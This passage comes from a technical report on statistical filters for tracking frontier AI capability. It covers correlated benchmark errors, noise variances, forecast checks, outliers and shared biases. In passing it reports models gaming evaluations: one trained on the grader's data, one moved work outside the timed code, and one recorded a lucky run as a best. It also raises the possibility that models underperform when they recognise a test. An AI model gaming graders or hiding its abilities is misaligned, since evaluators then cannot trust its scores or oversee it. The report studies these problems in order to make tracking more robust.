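Some of these causes can affect more than one kind of reading. For example, Anthropic uses language models to grade both CoBench answers and programming sessions, so a change of grader could affect both a benchmark and telemetry. If leaked answers inflated a benchmark score to a record high, the publicity could also attract new users, and usage would rise along with the error in the score.

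Costa audited how far public measurements of AI progress share a source. The audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 and contains 71 quantitative results about AI systems, 62 of them benchmark results. METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71, or 73.2%. These 52 results are not independent checks, because they depend on the same tasks, testing rules and choice of curve. Costa attributes the problem to the lack of a similar programme run by anyone else for long enough to reveal errors specific to METR's, and doesn't blame METR.

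Costa calculates that the 71 results, which come from 16 sources, are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented sources. The calculation uses the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the sources' squared shares. METR's squared share is 0.54, and those of the other fifteen sources add up to less than 0.01. Dividing 1 by the total of 0.542 gives 1.85.

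This number measures how concentrated the results are among sources, not how correlated their errors are. In the extreme case where all results from a source have the same error, and different sources have independent errors of equal size, a plain average of the 71 errors would be as noisy as an average of 1.85 independent ones. Giving each source equal weight would raise that to 16. METR's 52 results share only part of their error, so together they contain more information than a single result would. The audit is a selected sample of public evidence and has no usage logs or incident counts. A developer has many more tests of its own, but most of them may depend on the same staff and tools.

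Splitting a reading into parts can make the problem worse without anyone noticing. Suppose an evaluator splits a benchmark with a variance of 9 into two halves and enters each as a separate reading. If all the noise is luck on individual questions, each half has a variance of 18, and together they have the same precision as the whole benchmark, 2/18 = 1/9. But if all the noise comes from a poor prompt, both halves share the same error, and each has a variance of 9. The filter then calculates a combined precision of 2/9, which doubles the benchmark's weight even though the split added no information.

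The same thing happens when an evaluator enters both an index and one of its benchmarks. The ECI includes FrontierMath, for example, so a filter that used both would count FrontierMath twice.

### The effective number of readings

A short calculation shows how much information correlated readings contain. Suppose there are n readings, each with variance R, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum has n terms of size R and n(n − 1) terms of size rR, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

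R (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

An average of independent readings would have a variance of R divided by their number. The effective number of readings is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Ten readings with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or 1.8. This is close to Costa's 1.85, but only by coincidence. Adding more readings hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r:

| Correlation between errors | 3 readings | 10 readings | 100 readings | Upper limit |
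|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the running example, suppose three benchmark scores arrive in month three, each with a variance of 9, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average has a variance of 6. A filter that treats them as independent assumes a variance of 3, so it gives the average 70% of the weight and the prediction 30%, and reports a variance of 2.1. The true variance is

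0.3² × 7 + 0.7² × 6 = 3.6

One benchmark score alone would have lowered the variance to 3.9. The two extra scores reduce it by only another 0.3, but the filter calculates a further reduction of 1.8, so its 95% interval would contain the true level only about 87% of the time.

The error grows in the tails. If all three scores were 105, the filter would compute a chance of about 0.007% that the level is above 110. Including the correlation would raise that chance to about 0.06%, nine times as high.

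### Four ways to allow for shared errors

The most direct remedy is to give the filter a full error covariance matrix, with R on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of errors elsewhere. In the example, each covariance is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The three readings together then get 54% of the weight instead of 70%, and the filter's variance is 3.2, which is correct. When all the errors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, multiplying each R by 1 + (n − 1) r and treating the readings as independent gives the same result. In the example, each score would be entered with a variance of 18.

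The disadvantage is that the evaluator has to know the correlations. Ten readings have 45 pairs, and a few rounds of testing a year aren't enough to estimate 45 correlations reliably. A rough guess is good enough for the estimate itself, though. If the true correlation is 0.5, guessing 0.3 or 0.8 still gives a true variance of about 3.3. The reported variance does change, to 2.8 for the low guess and 3.7 for the high one. The high guess is better for a safety tracker, because it makes the tracker slightly overstate its uncertainty.

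A full matrix can also give a reading a negative weight. Suppose two readings have standard deviations of 3 and 5 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weighted average gives the noisier reading a weight of −0.3, so a higher score on that benchmark would lower the capability estimate. This is correct if the correlation is 0.8, because the noisier reading then mainly helps to estimate the error in the better one. But if the correlation is wrong, the negative weight can add error, and dropping the noisier reading would then be better.

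The second remedy is to track the shared error as an extra state. Each reading becomes

zᵢ = x + e + vᵢ

where e is the shared error and vᵢ is now the noise in that reading alone. Cai and colleagues do something similar when they give each family of models a hidden variable that affects all its members. In the example, giving e and each vᵢ a variance of 4.5 reproduces the correlation of 0.5. The filter attributes 54% of the average forecast error to the level, 35% to the shared error and the rest to individual noise.

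After one round of testing, the extra state gives the same variance as the full covariance matrix, 3.2. The two methods can differ in the next round, three months later, when the predicted variance has risen to 6.2. If the shared error is new each time, three more scores reduce the variance to 3.1. If the error is exactly the same as before, perhaps because the developer used the same inadequate tools, the variance falls only to 3.7. The extra state accounts for the repeated error, whereas a separate covariance matrix for each round would wrongly give 3.1. A scheduled evaluation with better tools can separate the level from the shared error, unless it has the same error.

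An extra state is especially useful for user growth, because the evaluator can measure user growth directly. Suppose two counts, filter flags and attacks, each have 200 events and a slope of 0.1, and the evaluator knows the number of users only to within 30%. In index points, each count has a variance of 0.5 from Poisson noise and 9 from the unknown exposure. The two errors have a correlation of 0.95, so the second count adds almost no information. Learning the number of users to within 10% would lower the variance of the two counts' average from about 9.3 to 1.3. The user figures enter the filter as a reading of exposure that doesn't depend on capability.

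The third remedy is to track several latent levels, which suits cases where the differences between models reflect real abilities, not errors. The evaluator could use one state for the general level and another for the dangerous ability's departure from it. In the earlier example, where the departure has a variance of 9, the dangerous ability has a variance of 7 + 9 = 16 before any reading in month three. One general benchmark with an error variance of 9 reduces this to 12.9, and one equally noisy test of the dangerous ability reduces it to 5.8. The specific test would be more useful even if its error variance were as high as 67, so a domain index with six times the error variance of a general one could still be the better reading.

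Each extra level requires more data and more decisions. Cai and colleagues show that mixing the abilities in different proportions can leave the predictions unchanged, so the scores alone don't determine what each level means. They solve this by choosing anchor benchmarks that each measure only one ability. A tracker with a few dozen readings probably can't support more than two levels, and it needs at least one regular test of the specific danger to anchor the second.

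The fourth remedy, covariance intersection, works when the evaluator knows nothing about the correlation. It is due to Uhlmann, who was also one of the writers on the filter's Gaussian assumption. Suppose two estimates a and b have variances A and B. The combined estimate c has variance C, where

1/C = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

c = C (ω a/A + (1 − ω) b/B)

and ω is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen to make C as small as possible. The ordinary formula adds the two precisions in full. Covariance intersection adds only a fraction of each, and the fractions sum to 1. As long as A and B are themselves large enough, C is never smaller than the true variance, whatever the correlation.

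With a single level, this guarantee means losing the information in the less precise estimate. The combined precision is a weighted average of the two precisions, so it is highest when all the weight goes to the better estimate. Covariance intersection would therefore discard a reading with a variance of 9 if the prediction had a variance of 7. The method is more useful with two levels. Suppose one estimate has a variance of 4 for the general level and 16 for the cyber level, and another has 16 and 4. With ω at one half, the combined variance is 6.4 for each level. That is twice the 3.2 that independent estimates would give, but the variances for the two levels add up to 12.8, compared with 20 for either estimate alone.

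An evaluator with one level can still use the method on a group of suspect readings before combining them with the prediction. The three benchmark scores have equal variances, so covariance intersection can average them and assign the average a variance of 9, as if they were one reading. The table compares the options when the true correlation is 0.5:

| Method | Weight on the readings | Reported variance | True variance |
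|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all three as independent | 70% | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Full error covariance | 54% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Covariance intersection within the group | 44% | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Use one score and discard the others | 44% | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Averaging the group and counting the average as one reading loses little accuracy and requires no estimate of the correlation, which makes it a good default for several scores from the same round of testing. But it still assumes that the errors in the scores are unrelated to the error in the prediction, so it doesn't protect against an error that persists from one round to the next.

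### Treating each kind of reading

Benchmark scores come closest to sharing one level, and a general index is a reasonable reading of overall progress. To track a specific danger, the evaluator should add a second level and a test aimed at that danger. The evaluator should also group scores that share tasks, tools or a grader, and count a whole round of testing as one or two readings, however many benchmarks it contains.

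Usage telemetry depends less closely on the same level, and its measures are strongly correlated because user growth affects them all. Five figures from the same logs may contain little more information than one unless the evaluator also tracks exposure. But most of what distorts telemetry doesn't affect benchmarks, so one good telemetry reading is valuable. In the running example, a second benchmark whose error has a correlation of 0.5 with the first adds as much information as an independent telemetry reading with a variance of 27, three times the benchmark's. A developer that already runs many similar benchmarks may therefore gain more from a rough but independent measure of how its models perform in use than from another similar one.

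Incident counts often depend on the level of the models attackers can get, which is different from the level a tracker for automated research estimates, so they don't belong in that tracker. In a tracker for public misuse, they need an extra state for the number of attackers. User figures from one developer measure that number poorly, because many attackers use open models or stolen access. Until someone measures it better, incident counts should have a large variance so that they move the estimate very little.

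## Setting the noise variances and checking the forecasts

The running example has a process variance, Q, of 1 a month and a measurement variance, R, of 9. In practice an evaluator has to estimate both, often from a handful of readings, and then check that the filter's forecasts are as accurate as the two variances imply.

### Estimating R outside the filter

The most direct way to estimate R is to test the same model several times and calculate the variance of its scores, but a precise estimate takes many tests. If the scores from five tests have a variance of 9, the 95% interval for R runs from 3.2 to 74. With ten tests and the same variance, it still runs from 4.3 to 30.

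The repeated tests should also vary everything that could change from one quarter's test to the next. If one team reruns the same questions with the same prompt, the measured variance includes randomness in the answers but not the effect of the choice of prompt or tools. It would be better for two or three teams to test the model separately, each using its own elicitation methods.

The evaluator has to keep every result, because reporting only the best of several benchmark runs biases the reading upward and hides the variance. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview making the same mistake. After making a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code, and recorded a time about two standard deviations from the typical one as a new best.

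Resampling is a cheaper way to estimate R. It measures how much a score varies across random subsets of the questions or benchmarks. The AECI's intervals come from resampling, but they can't be used directly to set R because they are lopsided and probably too narrow. For Mythos 5.1, the upper half of Anthropic's interval corresponds to an R of about 12.8 and the lower half to 3.7. A safety tracker should use the larger value, because the main concern is how far the level could be above the score.

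Every subset also comes from the same collection of benchmarks. If that collection favours one kind of skill, the resulting error affects all the refits, and probably the next model's score too, so resampling can't measure it. Leaving out whole families of related benchmarks would reveal more of this error, and Anthropic did this to check its estimate of the change in slope.

Prior judgement can make up for a shortage of tests. If the evaluator's initial estimate is R₀, and they trust it as much as n₀ independent results, a simple way to combine it with a measured variance s² is

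R = (n₀ R₀ + n s²) / (n₀ + n)

where n is the number of tests minus one, because the tests also have to determine the average. With an initial estimate of 9, a weight of ten and five tests with a variance of 20, R becomes (90 + 80) / 14, or 12.1. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, use a formula of this kind for several variances in a model of the American economy.

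### Maximum likelihood

Another option is to choose the values of Q and R that best explain the readings. The evaluator runs the filter with one pair of values and records each forecast error, e, along with its predicted variance, S = P⁻ + R. Leaving out a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood is

−½ Σ (ln S + e² / S)

The first term penalises a predicted variance that is larger than necessary, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with their predicted variance. The evaluator tries many pairs of noise variances and keeps the pair with the highest total.

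Q and R can't be determined separately from the size of the errors alone. In month three of the running example, S is 4 + 3Q + R, which equals 16 when Q is 1 and R is 9, when Q is 3 and R is 3, and when Q is 0 and R is 12.

The order of the readings does contain information about the difference. Measurement noise raises one reading and has gone by the next, so the readings rise and then fall back. Process noise raises the level permanently. For quarterly readings, the changes from one reading to the next have

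variance = 3Q + 2R

covariance between neighbouring changes = −R

The correlation between neighbouring changes is therefore −R / (3Q + 2R). It is 0 if all the noise is process noise, −0.5 if all of it is measurement noise, and −0.43 in the running example. Two years of quarterly readings give eight readings but only seven changes, and a correlation estimated from seven changes has a standard error of almost 0.4. The possible values, from 0 to −0.5, span little more than one standard error, so the readings contain almost no information about how to divide the noise between Q and R.

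### What happens with a hundred readings

Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, showed that the problem can persist with much more data. They simulated 1,400 series of 100 readings each, with seven amounts of process noise, using their main model, in which the level tends to return to an average instead of wandering freely. They estimated the level in each series twice, once with the true variances and once with variances fitted to the readings. In 29.6% of the series, the typical error in the level was at least 50% larger with the fitted variances than with the true ones.

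Fits failed most often when measurement noise was much larger than process noise, which is when a filter is most needed. In many of these cases the software estimated the measurement noise as close to zero, so the estimated level followed the readings. Using series of 500 readings reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

A random walk, which is closer to the running example, gave better results. Some fits still failed when the standard deviation of the measurement noise was ten times that of the process noise. The ratio in the running example is 1.7 over a quarter, so fitting a capability tracker would be easier if it had a hundred readings.

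The researchers first noticed the problem in data on 15 polar bears walking on drifting sea ice. For three bears, the fitted error in the ice data was almost zero, although they had used the same kind of ice as the others. Their estimated walking distances were also among the highest. A fitted variance near zero is a useful warning sign, since no evaluator would believe a benchmark measures capability perfectly. Bayesian fits with vague priors were still biased but produced no zeros, which made the problem harder to notice.

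Fixing the measurement noise at its true value reduced the share of bad fits from 29.6% to 5.0%. An evaluator should therefore estimate R from repeated tests and use the likelihood only for Q. Auger-Méthé and colleagues also cite research on animal populations suggesting that several counts per survey can help more than a longer time series. The equivalent for a tracker would be running a few separate tests each quarter.

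If Q is still uncertain, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. With quarterly readings in the running example, a Q four times too high raises the true variance of the estimate from 3.9 to 4.9, and a Q four times too low raises it to 5.1. The loss of accuracy is similar, but the variance the filter computes is too high in the first case, at 6.0, and too low in the second, at 2.3, so underestimating Q makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

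### Three checks on the forecast errors

If the assumptions hold, the forecast errors average zero, are uncorrelated over time and have the variance the filter predicts. The evaluator can check all three properties. In the running example, quarterly forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

The average of eight such errors has a standard error of 1.4, so an average more than 2.8 points from zero is suspicious. A wrong drift is one likely cause. If the level rises by 2.2 points a month and the filter expects 1.1, the forecast errors settle at an average of 7.6 points, which the check would easily catch. A drift that is wrong by 0.4 points a month produces an average of about 2.8, so the check would miss it half the time.

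The second check is the correlation between each forecast error and the next. For a filter with a constant gain K, their covariance is

(1 − K) P⁻ − K R

where P⁻ and R are the true variances, not the ones the evaluator assumed. This is zero only when K equals P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), the best gain. A positive covariance means that the gain is too low, so the filter corrects only part of each error and makes a similar one next time. A negative covariance means that it overcorrects. With eight errors, the correlation has to be about 0.7 in either direction before it is clearly different from zero.

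The third check uses the normalised squared forecast error:

e² / (P⁻ + R)

The squared forecast error divided by its predicted variance should average 1. In the running example, this ratio is 0.18 for the score of 105 and 16 for the score of 119.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the sum of N such ratios has a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. For eight readings, the sum falls between 2.18 and 17.53 in 95% of cases, so an average between 0.27 and 2.19 passes the check. A higher average suggests that the filter's variances are too small, and a lower one suggests that they are too large.

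This range is so wide that passing is only weak evidence that the variances are right. If the true variance of the forecast errors were twice what the filter predicted, the filter would still pass the test on eight readings about 64% of the time. Detecting such a mistake with 90% reliability takes about forty readings, or ten years of quarterly tests. With monthly readings, the passing range would narrow to 0.52 to 1.64 after two years. An evaluator could also pool the errors from several trackers, though a surprise that affects the whole industry would be counted once for each tracker.

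### Testing on past data

An evaluator with a few years of readings can test how well the filter would have performed. The test is fair only if each forecast uses only data that existed at the time. The evaluator starts at an early date, sets Q and R from the readings up to that date, forecasts the next reading, records the error, and repeats this for each later date. An index such as the AECI changes at every refit, so the evaluator also needs the scores as they stood on each date.

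The New York Fed tested its nowcasting model this way. Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the estimates the model would have produced for each quarter from spring 2006, using the figures available at the time, before later revisions. They updated the estimates every Friday and refitted the parameters once a quarter.

Some hindsight remained because economists developed the model's techniques after many of the events in the test, so the researchers call the results "historical reconstructions" rather than forecasts. A capability tracker would have the same problem. Anyone who sets Q today knows about the jump at Mythos Preview and may choose a value that makes that jump look ordinary. The best evidence therefore comes from forecasts that the evaluator writes down, together with Q and R, before each new score arrives.

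### Six failures and how to recognise them

When the checks do fail, the pattern of forecast errors can help identify the cause:

| Failure | Likely cause | Pattern of forecast errors | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| R too small | R covers only luck on individual questions | Too large, often alternating in sign | Estimate R from separate tests |
| Q too small | The evaluator set Q during a calm period | Too large, with the same sign for long periods | Raise Q and give it a minimum |
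| Outlier | Cheating or faulty software | One large error, then smaller ones of opposite sign | Examine the test and repeat it |
| Measurement errors correlated over time | The same bug or tools in several tests | Same sign for long periods, but not too large | Track the shared error as an extra state |
| Noise that changes size | Saturation or a new kind of model | Large errors close together in time | Calculate R separately for each reading |
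| Sudden step | A much better model | One large error, then smaller ones of the same sign | Raise Q for that month only |

Setting either R or Q too small makes the filter overconfident, but too small an R raises the gain and too small a Q lowers it. The next table shows the long-run effects of each error in the running example with quarterly readings. In both cases the filter reports a variance of 1.5.

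| Setting | Gain | True variance of the estimate | Average normalised squared error | Correlation between successive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.43 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| R of 2.25 instead of 9 | 0.67 | 4.9 | 2.5 | −0.20 |
| Q of 0.1 instead of 1 | 0.17 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 0.37 |

The mistake in Q harms the estimate more but is harder to detect. With eight readings, the chi-squared test would detect the mistake in R about half the time and the mistake in Q about 30% of the time.

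### Divergence

In the extreme case the evaluator sets Q to zero. The filter then treats all unexpected movement as measurement noise, and every reading makes it more confident. In the running example the gain at the nth reading is

1 / (n + 2.25)

so by the eighth quarterly reading it has fallen to 0.10, and the reported standard deviation is 0.9 points. The filter now barely responds to new readings. Engineers call this divergence, because the estimate can move further and further from the true level while the reported variance keeps shrinking.

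Suppose the drift then doubles to 2.2 points a month. A year later the estimate is on average 10.9 points too low, and the filter computes a standard deviation of 0.8. If Q were 1, the estimate would be 3.9 points too low.

Divergence shows up in the forecast errors. The four quarterly errors in that year would average 3.3, 6.3, 9.1 and 11.7 points, against a predicted standard deviation of about 3.1. An evaluator who checked them would probably notice the divergence by the third quarter. The usual fix is to set a minimum value for Q. Another is to multiply the predicted variance by a number slightly above 1 at every step, so that old readings gradually lose weight.

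### Adaptive filters

An adaptive filter re-estimates Q and R from its own forecast errors. The control engineer Raman Mehra published a well-known method in 1970, which uses the correlations between errors. For a single level and a constant gain K, the evaluator needs only the variance of the forecast errors, C₀, and the covariance between successive errors, C₁:

P⁻ = C₁ + K C₀

R = C₀ − P⁻

In the earlier example, where the filter uses a Q of 0.1 instead of the true value of 1, K is 0.17, C₀ is 19.6 and C₁ is 7.4. The formulas give a P⁻ of 10.6 and the correct R of 9.0. Calculating Q from how much the variance grows between readings also gives the correct value, 1.

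These results depend on an accurate estimate of C₁, which requires a long series. With eight forecast errors, the standard error of C₁ is about 7, so the same calculation could easily produce an R of 2 or 16. Mehra's method suits a sensor that takes thousands of readings, so a capability tracker could use it at most as a rough check.

Simpler adaptive filters adjust one variance until the expected squared error matches the average of the last few. They need less data, but the evaluator has to decide in advance which variance to adjust. Suppose the last four squared errors are 16, 16, 16 and 256, which average 76, while the expected squared error was 16, with 7 from the prediction variance P⁻ and 9 from the measurement noise variance R. Treating the excess as measurement noise raises R to 69 and lowers the gain to 0.09, so the next reading barely changes the estimate. Treating it as movement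 in the level raises P⁻ to 67 and the gain to 0.88, so the estimate moves most of the way to the next reading.

### Outliers and real jumps

The score of 119.3 in the running example could be an outlier or a real jump in capability. A common way to handle outliers is to discard any reading more than three standard deviations from the forecast. This score is four standard deviations away, so the filter would reject it and keep its estimate of 103.3.

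If the jump was real and the level then rises at the usual drift, the next readings will also be about 16 points above the forecast. The predicted variance grows so slowly that, on average, the filter would reject five quarterly readings in a row and accept the sixth, 15 months after the jump. Its estimate would pass the danger threshold of 110 in the tenth month through ordinary drift alone, about seven months late.

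Heavy-tailed noise is a gentler repair, but it can also hide a jump. Suppose the evaluator replaces the bell curve for the measurement noise with the heavy-tailed distribution that Roth and colleagues used, and leaves the prediction as it is. The filter then treats a very surprising score as a probable mistake. If the heavy tails are in the prediction instead, the filter treats the same score as a probable jump:

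| Where the heavy tails are | Most likely level after a score of 119.3 |
|---|---|
| Measurement noise only | 105.0 |
| Neither | 110.3 |
| Prediction only | 116.9 |

With heavy tails in the measurement noise only, a score of 105 would give a level of 104.2. Raising the score by 14 points would therefore raise the estimate by less than one point. That is sensible when the readings come from a faulty thermometer, but dangerous in a tracker meant to detect jumps.

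The next reading helps distinguish the two explanations. After the ordinary filter raises its estimate to 110.3, the next forecast error should be about −7 points if the score was an outlier and +9 if the jump was real. The gap is four standard deviations, so one more reading would usually show which explanation is right. For a jump of 5.8 points, like the one at Mythos Preview, the predicted errors are −2.5 and +3.3, so one more quarterly reading would typically favour the right explanation by only about three to one.

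Waiting three months for that reading would be a mistake, because a second test with different tools takes days. The evaluator can also read the transcripts. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained a forecasting model on them. In another, it moved the main computation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded the trials that its checks flagged and had people confirm the highest scores. Removing faulty results this way is better than a statistical repair, because it doesn't make the filter less sensitive to real gains.

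If the evidence favours a real jump, the evaluator can raise Q for that month only. This increases the predicted variance and the gain, so the filter's estimate moves most of the way to the new level. A permanently higher Q would also make the estimate follow ordinary noise.

### Errors that last and noise that changes size

Measurement errors can also persist across several readings. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even if they could use a million. It reran its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and updated the scores. If a tracker had used several affected readings, they would all have had similar errors.

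Such errors can make Q look too small when it isn't. Suppose successive quarterly measurement errors have a correlation of 0.5. Successive forecast errors in the running example then have a correlation of 0.31, as they might if Q were too small. But the normalised squared error averages 0.78, whereas too small a Q would raise it above 1. The forecasts look better than expected because the filter has included part of the measurement error in its estimate, and the next reading contains some of the same error. The estimate is worse than it appears, because its true variance is 5.9 and the filter reports 3.9. Raising Q would make the filter follow the lasting error more closely. The right fix is to track the error as an extra state that fades over time.

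The measurement noise can also change over time. The filter in the running example assumes an R of 9 throughout. Suppose the true R is 2 in the first year and 16 in the second, because the benchmark is approaching saturation. The normalised squared error would average roughly 0.4 in the first year and 1.6 in the second, but about 1.0 over both, so the two-year average would hide the change. Testing each year separately wouldn't reveal it either, because with only four readings any average from 0.12 to 2.79 passes. It is better to calculate R for each reading from the number of questions and the steepness of the benchmark's curve than to infer it from the errors.

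### The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast

Economists at the New York Fed had to rebuild a filter after its noise assumptions failed. Their Staff Nowcast, launched in April 2016, gives a weekly estimate of GDP growth in the current quarter. During the pandemic, the data moved far more than the model allowed for. The bank suspended the estimate in September 2021, citing uncertainty about the pandemic and the resulting volatility (quoted in SWFI's *FRBNY Suspends Nowcast Reporting Due to Volatility in Data*, 2021). It resumed weekly updates on 8 September 2023 (New York Fed, 2023).

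The new version has three main changes to the noise. First, the variances can change over time. The model has several hidden factors, which correspond to latent levels, and each data series has its own error. The logarithm of each variance follows a random walk:

ln σ²ₜ = ln σ²ₜ₋₁ + γ υₜ

Here υₜ is standard normal noise, and γ sets how quickly the variance can change. The variance can therefore rise in turbulent periods and fall again later.

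The second change is a multiplier for sudden shocks, which scales the standard deviation of a shock for one month alone. It is normally 1 but can occasionally take a value from 2 to 5. If the process noise in month three of the running example had a multiplier of 5, the predicted variance would rise from 7 to 31 and the gain from 0.44 to 0.78. A multiplier of 5 on the measurement noise instead would lower the gain to 0.03.

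The third change is an extra factor for the pandemic, active only from March to September 2020. It captures movements that many series shared in those months.

Having 35 data series helps the model distinguish outliers from real changes. If one series has large errors, the variance of its noise rises, so the model gives it less weight. If related series have large errors together, the variance of the common factor rises and the estimate moves further. A capability tracker could likewise respond more strongly when a benchmark, a telemetry reading and a set of transcripts all exceed their forecasts, as long as their errors are independent.

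In the reconstruction for spring 2020, the improved model's estimate of annualised GDP growth fell from −16.4% in mid-April to −143.1% in early May, after the April employment figures. That is impossible, since GDP cannot fall at an annual rate of more than 100%. The final estimate was −36.4%, close to the first official figure of −32.9%. The early May estimate was wrong by about 110 points, yet the 68% interval widened from 2.9 points to only 6.5 before narrowing to 2.8. The model's stated uncertainty was therefore unreliable even with outlier multipliers and variances that changed over time.

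The reconstruction also relies on hindsight. It adds the pandemic factor on 1 April 2020 with an end date of September, which nobody could have known then. A model running at the time would probably have done worse.

Before the pandemic, the new noise model made little difference. Its final estimates had a mean squared error of 1.3 against the first official figures, compared with 1.5 for the old model, and two months before the official release both models had an error of 2.2. From late 2020 to early 2023, the new model's final error was 7.7. Almuzara and colleagues give no figure for the old model in that period, so we can't tell from the published comparison how much the new noise model helped when the data were most volatile.

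Flexible noise also makes an estimate harder to explain, because some of its movement comes from changes to the model's parameters and outlier multipliers rather than from new or revised data. These changes caused 6.3% of the estimate's total movement from 2017 to 2019 and 19.0% in 2021 and 2022.

The New York Fed still publishes the Staff Nowcast, and its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)* page lists an update from 7 August 2026. A capability tracker could hardly copy the Nowcast's full noise model, because the bank fits it to monthly and quarterly data going back to 1985 and a tracker may have only a few dozen readings. The evaluator would have to set the size and frequency of the multipliers by judgement, and should allow them on both process noise and measurement noise. Otherwise the filter would treat every large surprise as a bad test.

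## Noise failures that the forecasts do not reveal

Unlike the failures described so far, a bias that every reading shares may leave no pattern in the forecast errors, so a tracker can pass every check while its estimate is several points too low.

### Why the readings determine only a sum

Suppose every reading is the latent level plus the same bias, b, plus noise:

zₜ = xₜ + b + vₜ

The readings determine only the sum of the level and the bias. If the level were 4 points higher in every month and the bias 4 points lower, every reading would be the same, so no analysis of the readings can distinguish a level of 104 with no bias from a level of 108 with a bias of −4.

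Forecasts don't help, because the sum moves just as the level does. If sₜ stands for xₜ + b, the equation in the running example becomes

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + d + wₜ

with the same drift and the same process noise. A filter built to track the level in fact tracks this sum, and tracks it well. Its forecast errors average zero, are uncorrelated over time and have the predicted variance, but its estimate of the level is wrong by b.

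The bias may show slightly in the first few forecast errors. If the scheduled evaluation was unbiased and every later quarterly reading is 4 points too low, the first forecast error averages −4 points, the second −2.3 and the third −1.3, as the estimate falls towards the biased readings. The average over eight readings is −1.1, smaller than its standard error of 1.4, so an evaluator would not notice the bias. If the scheduled evaluation had the same bias as the readings, the forecast errors would not show it at all.

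The damage is easiest to calculate for a level that doesn't move. Suppose the level has a prior variance of 4, the bias has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and each reading has an R of 9. As readings accumulate, their average approaches the sum. If the evaluator expected 100 and the average is 104, the best estimate puts half of the surprise in the level and half in the bias, because their prior variances are equal. The level is then 102, with a variance of

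4 − 4² / (4 + 4) = 2

and no number of readings can reduce it further. A filter that ignores the bias ends up at 104 and reports a variance near zero.

| Readings | Variance reported when ignoring the bias | True variance of that estimate | Variance when allowing for the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 4 | 2 |

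The filter that ignores the bias is most accurate after two readings, when its true variance is 3.0. Each later reading makes the estimate worse on average, because it pulls the estimate closer to the biased sum.

### When the evaluator can separate the two

Adding unbiased readings reduces the problem. In the fixed-level example, one unbiased reading with a variance of 4 lowers the limit from 2 to 1.3, and six lower it to 0.5. They also make the biased readings more useful. Once the evaluator knows the sum of the level and the bias, a better estimate of the level also gives a better estimate of the bias, which the evaluator can subtract from later scores.

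The other possibility is that the bias moves differently from the level. Suppose a share f of the bias survives from one quarter to the next, while the level rises by 3.3 points. Leaving out the noise, two successive readings are

z₁ = x + b

z₂ = x + 3.3 + f b

and subtracting one from the other gives

z₂ − z₁ − 3.3 = (f − 1) b

If half the bias fades each quarter, the left-hand side equals −0.5b, so the evaluator can work out b. If the bias is permanent, f is 1 and b drops out of the equation. Engineers would call the bias observable, meaning that enough readings would determine it, only when f is not 1.

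In practice, f has to be well below 1. If f is 0.95, a bias of 4 points changes the difference between two readings by only 0.2 points, while noise gives that difference a standard deviation of 4.6. The evaluator also has to know how the bias changes over time. If they assume it fades when it is permanent, the filter's estimate of the level will eventually include the whole bias.

Retesting an older model with new tools partly separates the two, since the model's level has not changed. But it measures only the change in the bias. If the old tools hid 6 points of ability and the new ones hide 4, the comparison shows a difference of 2 but does not reveal the 4 points still hidden.

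### Where a shared bias comes from

Weak elicitation is the most likely source of error shared across tests. ExploitBench tests how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and awards up to 16 flags for progress. In Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags when it could stop at any time, and 12.61 when the software prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early. With a slope of 0.1, that prompt raises the reading by 2.8 points, which equals two and a half months of drift in the running example. If every test in a tracker lacked such a prompt, all the readings could be too low together.

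The choice of model version can have the same effect. For its biology tests with human experts, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and it suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the released model's. Anthropic still considered the results relevant, but they modestly reduced its confidence.

A bias can also grow with capability, for example because harder tasks need better tools to bring out what a model can do. Suppose the tests capture only 80% of each point gained since the evaluation:

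zₜ = 100 + 0.8 (xₜ − 100) + vₜ

The readings then rise by 0.88 points a month instead of 1.1, and the gap grows by 2.6 points a year. The tracker would show the level crossing 110 about 2.3 months late. If the evaluator kept the drift at 1.1, the forecast errors would settle at an average of −1.5 points, too small to detect with eight readings. If the evaluator fitted the drift and Q to the readings, even this bias in the errors would disappear.

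Training on tasks that resemble a test biases readings upward. METR suspected this had happened with Mythos 5.1's result on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, the competition to train a small language model quickly. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on the same speedrun and on information from Anthropic. If training on similar tasks inflated both speedrun results, the second would appear to confirm the first. This bias causes early alarms, which are safer than late ones, but evaluators who learn to discount a test may also discount a real gain.

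Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which could make every test understate their abilities in the same way.

### Tests that show only a lower limit

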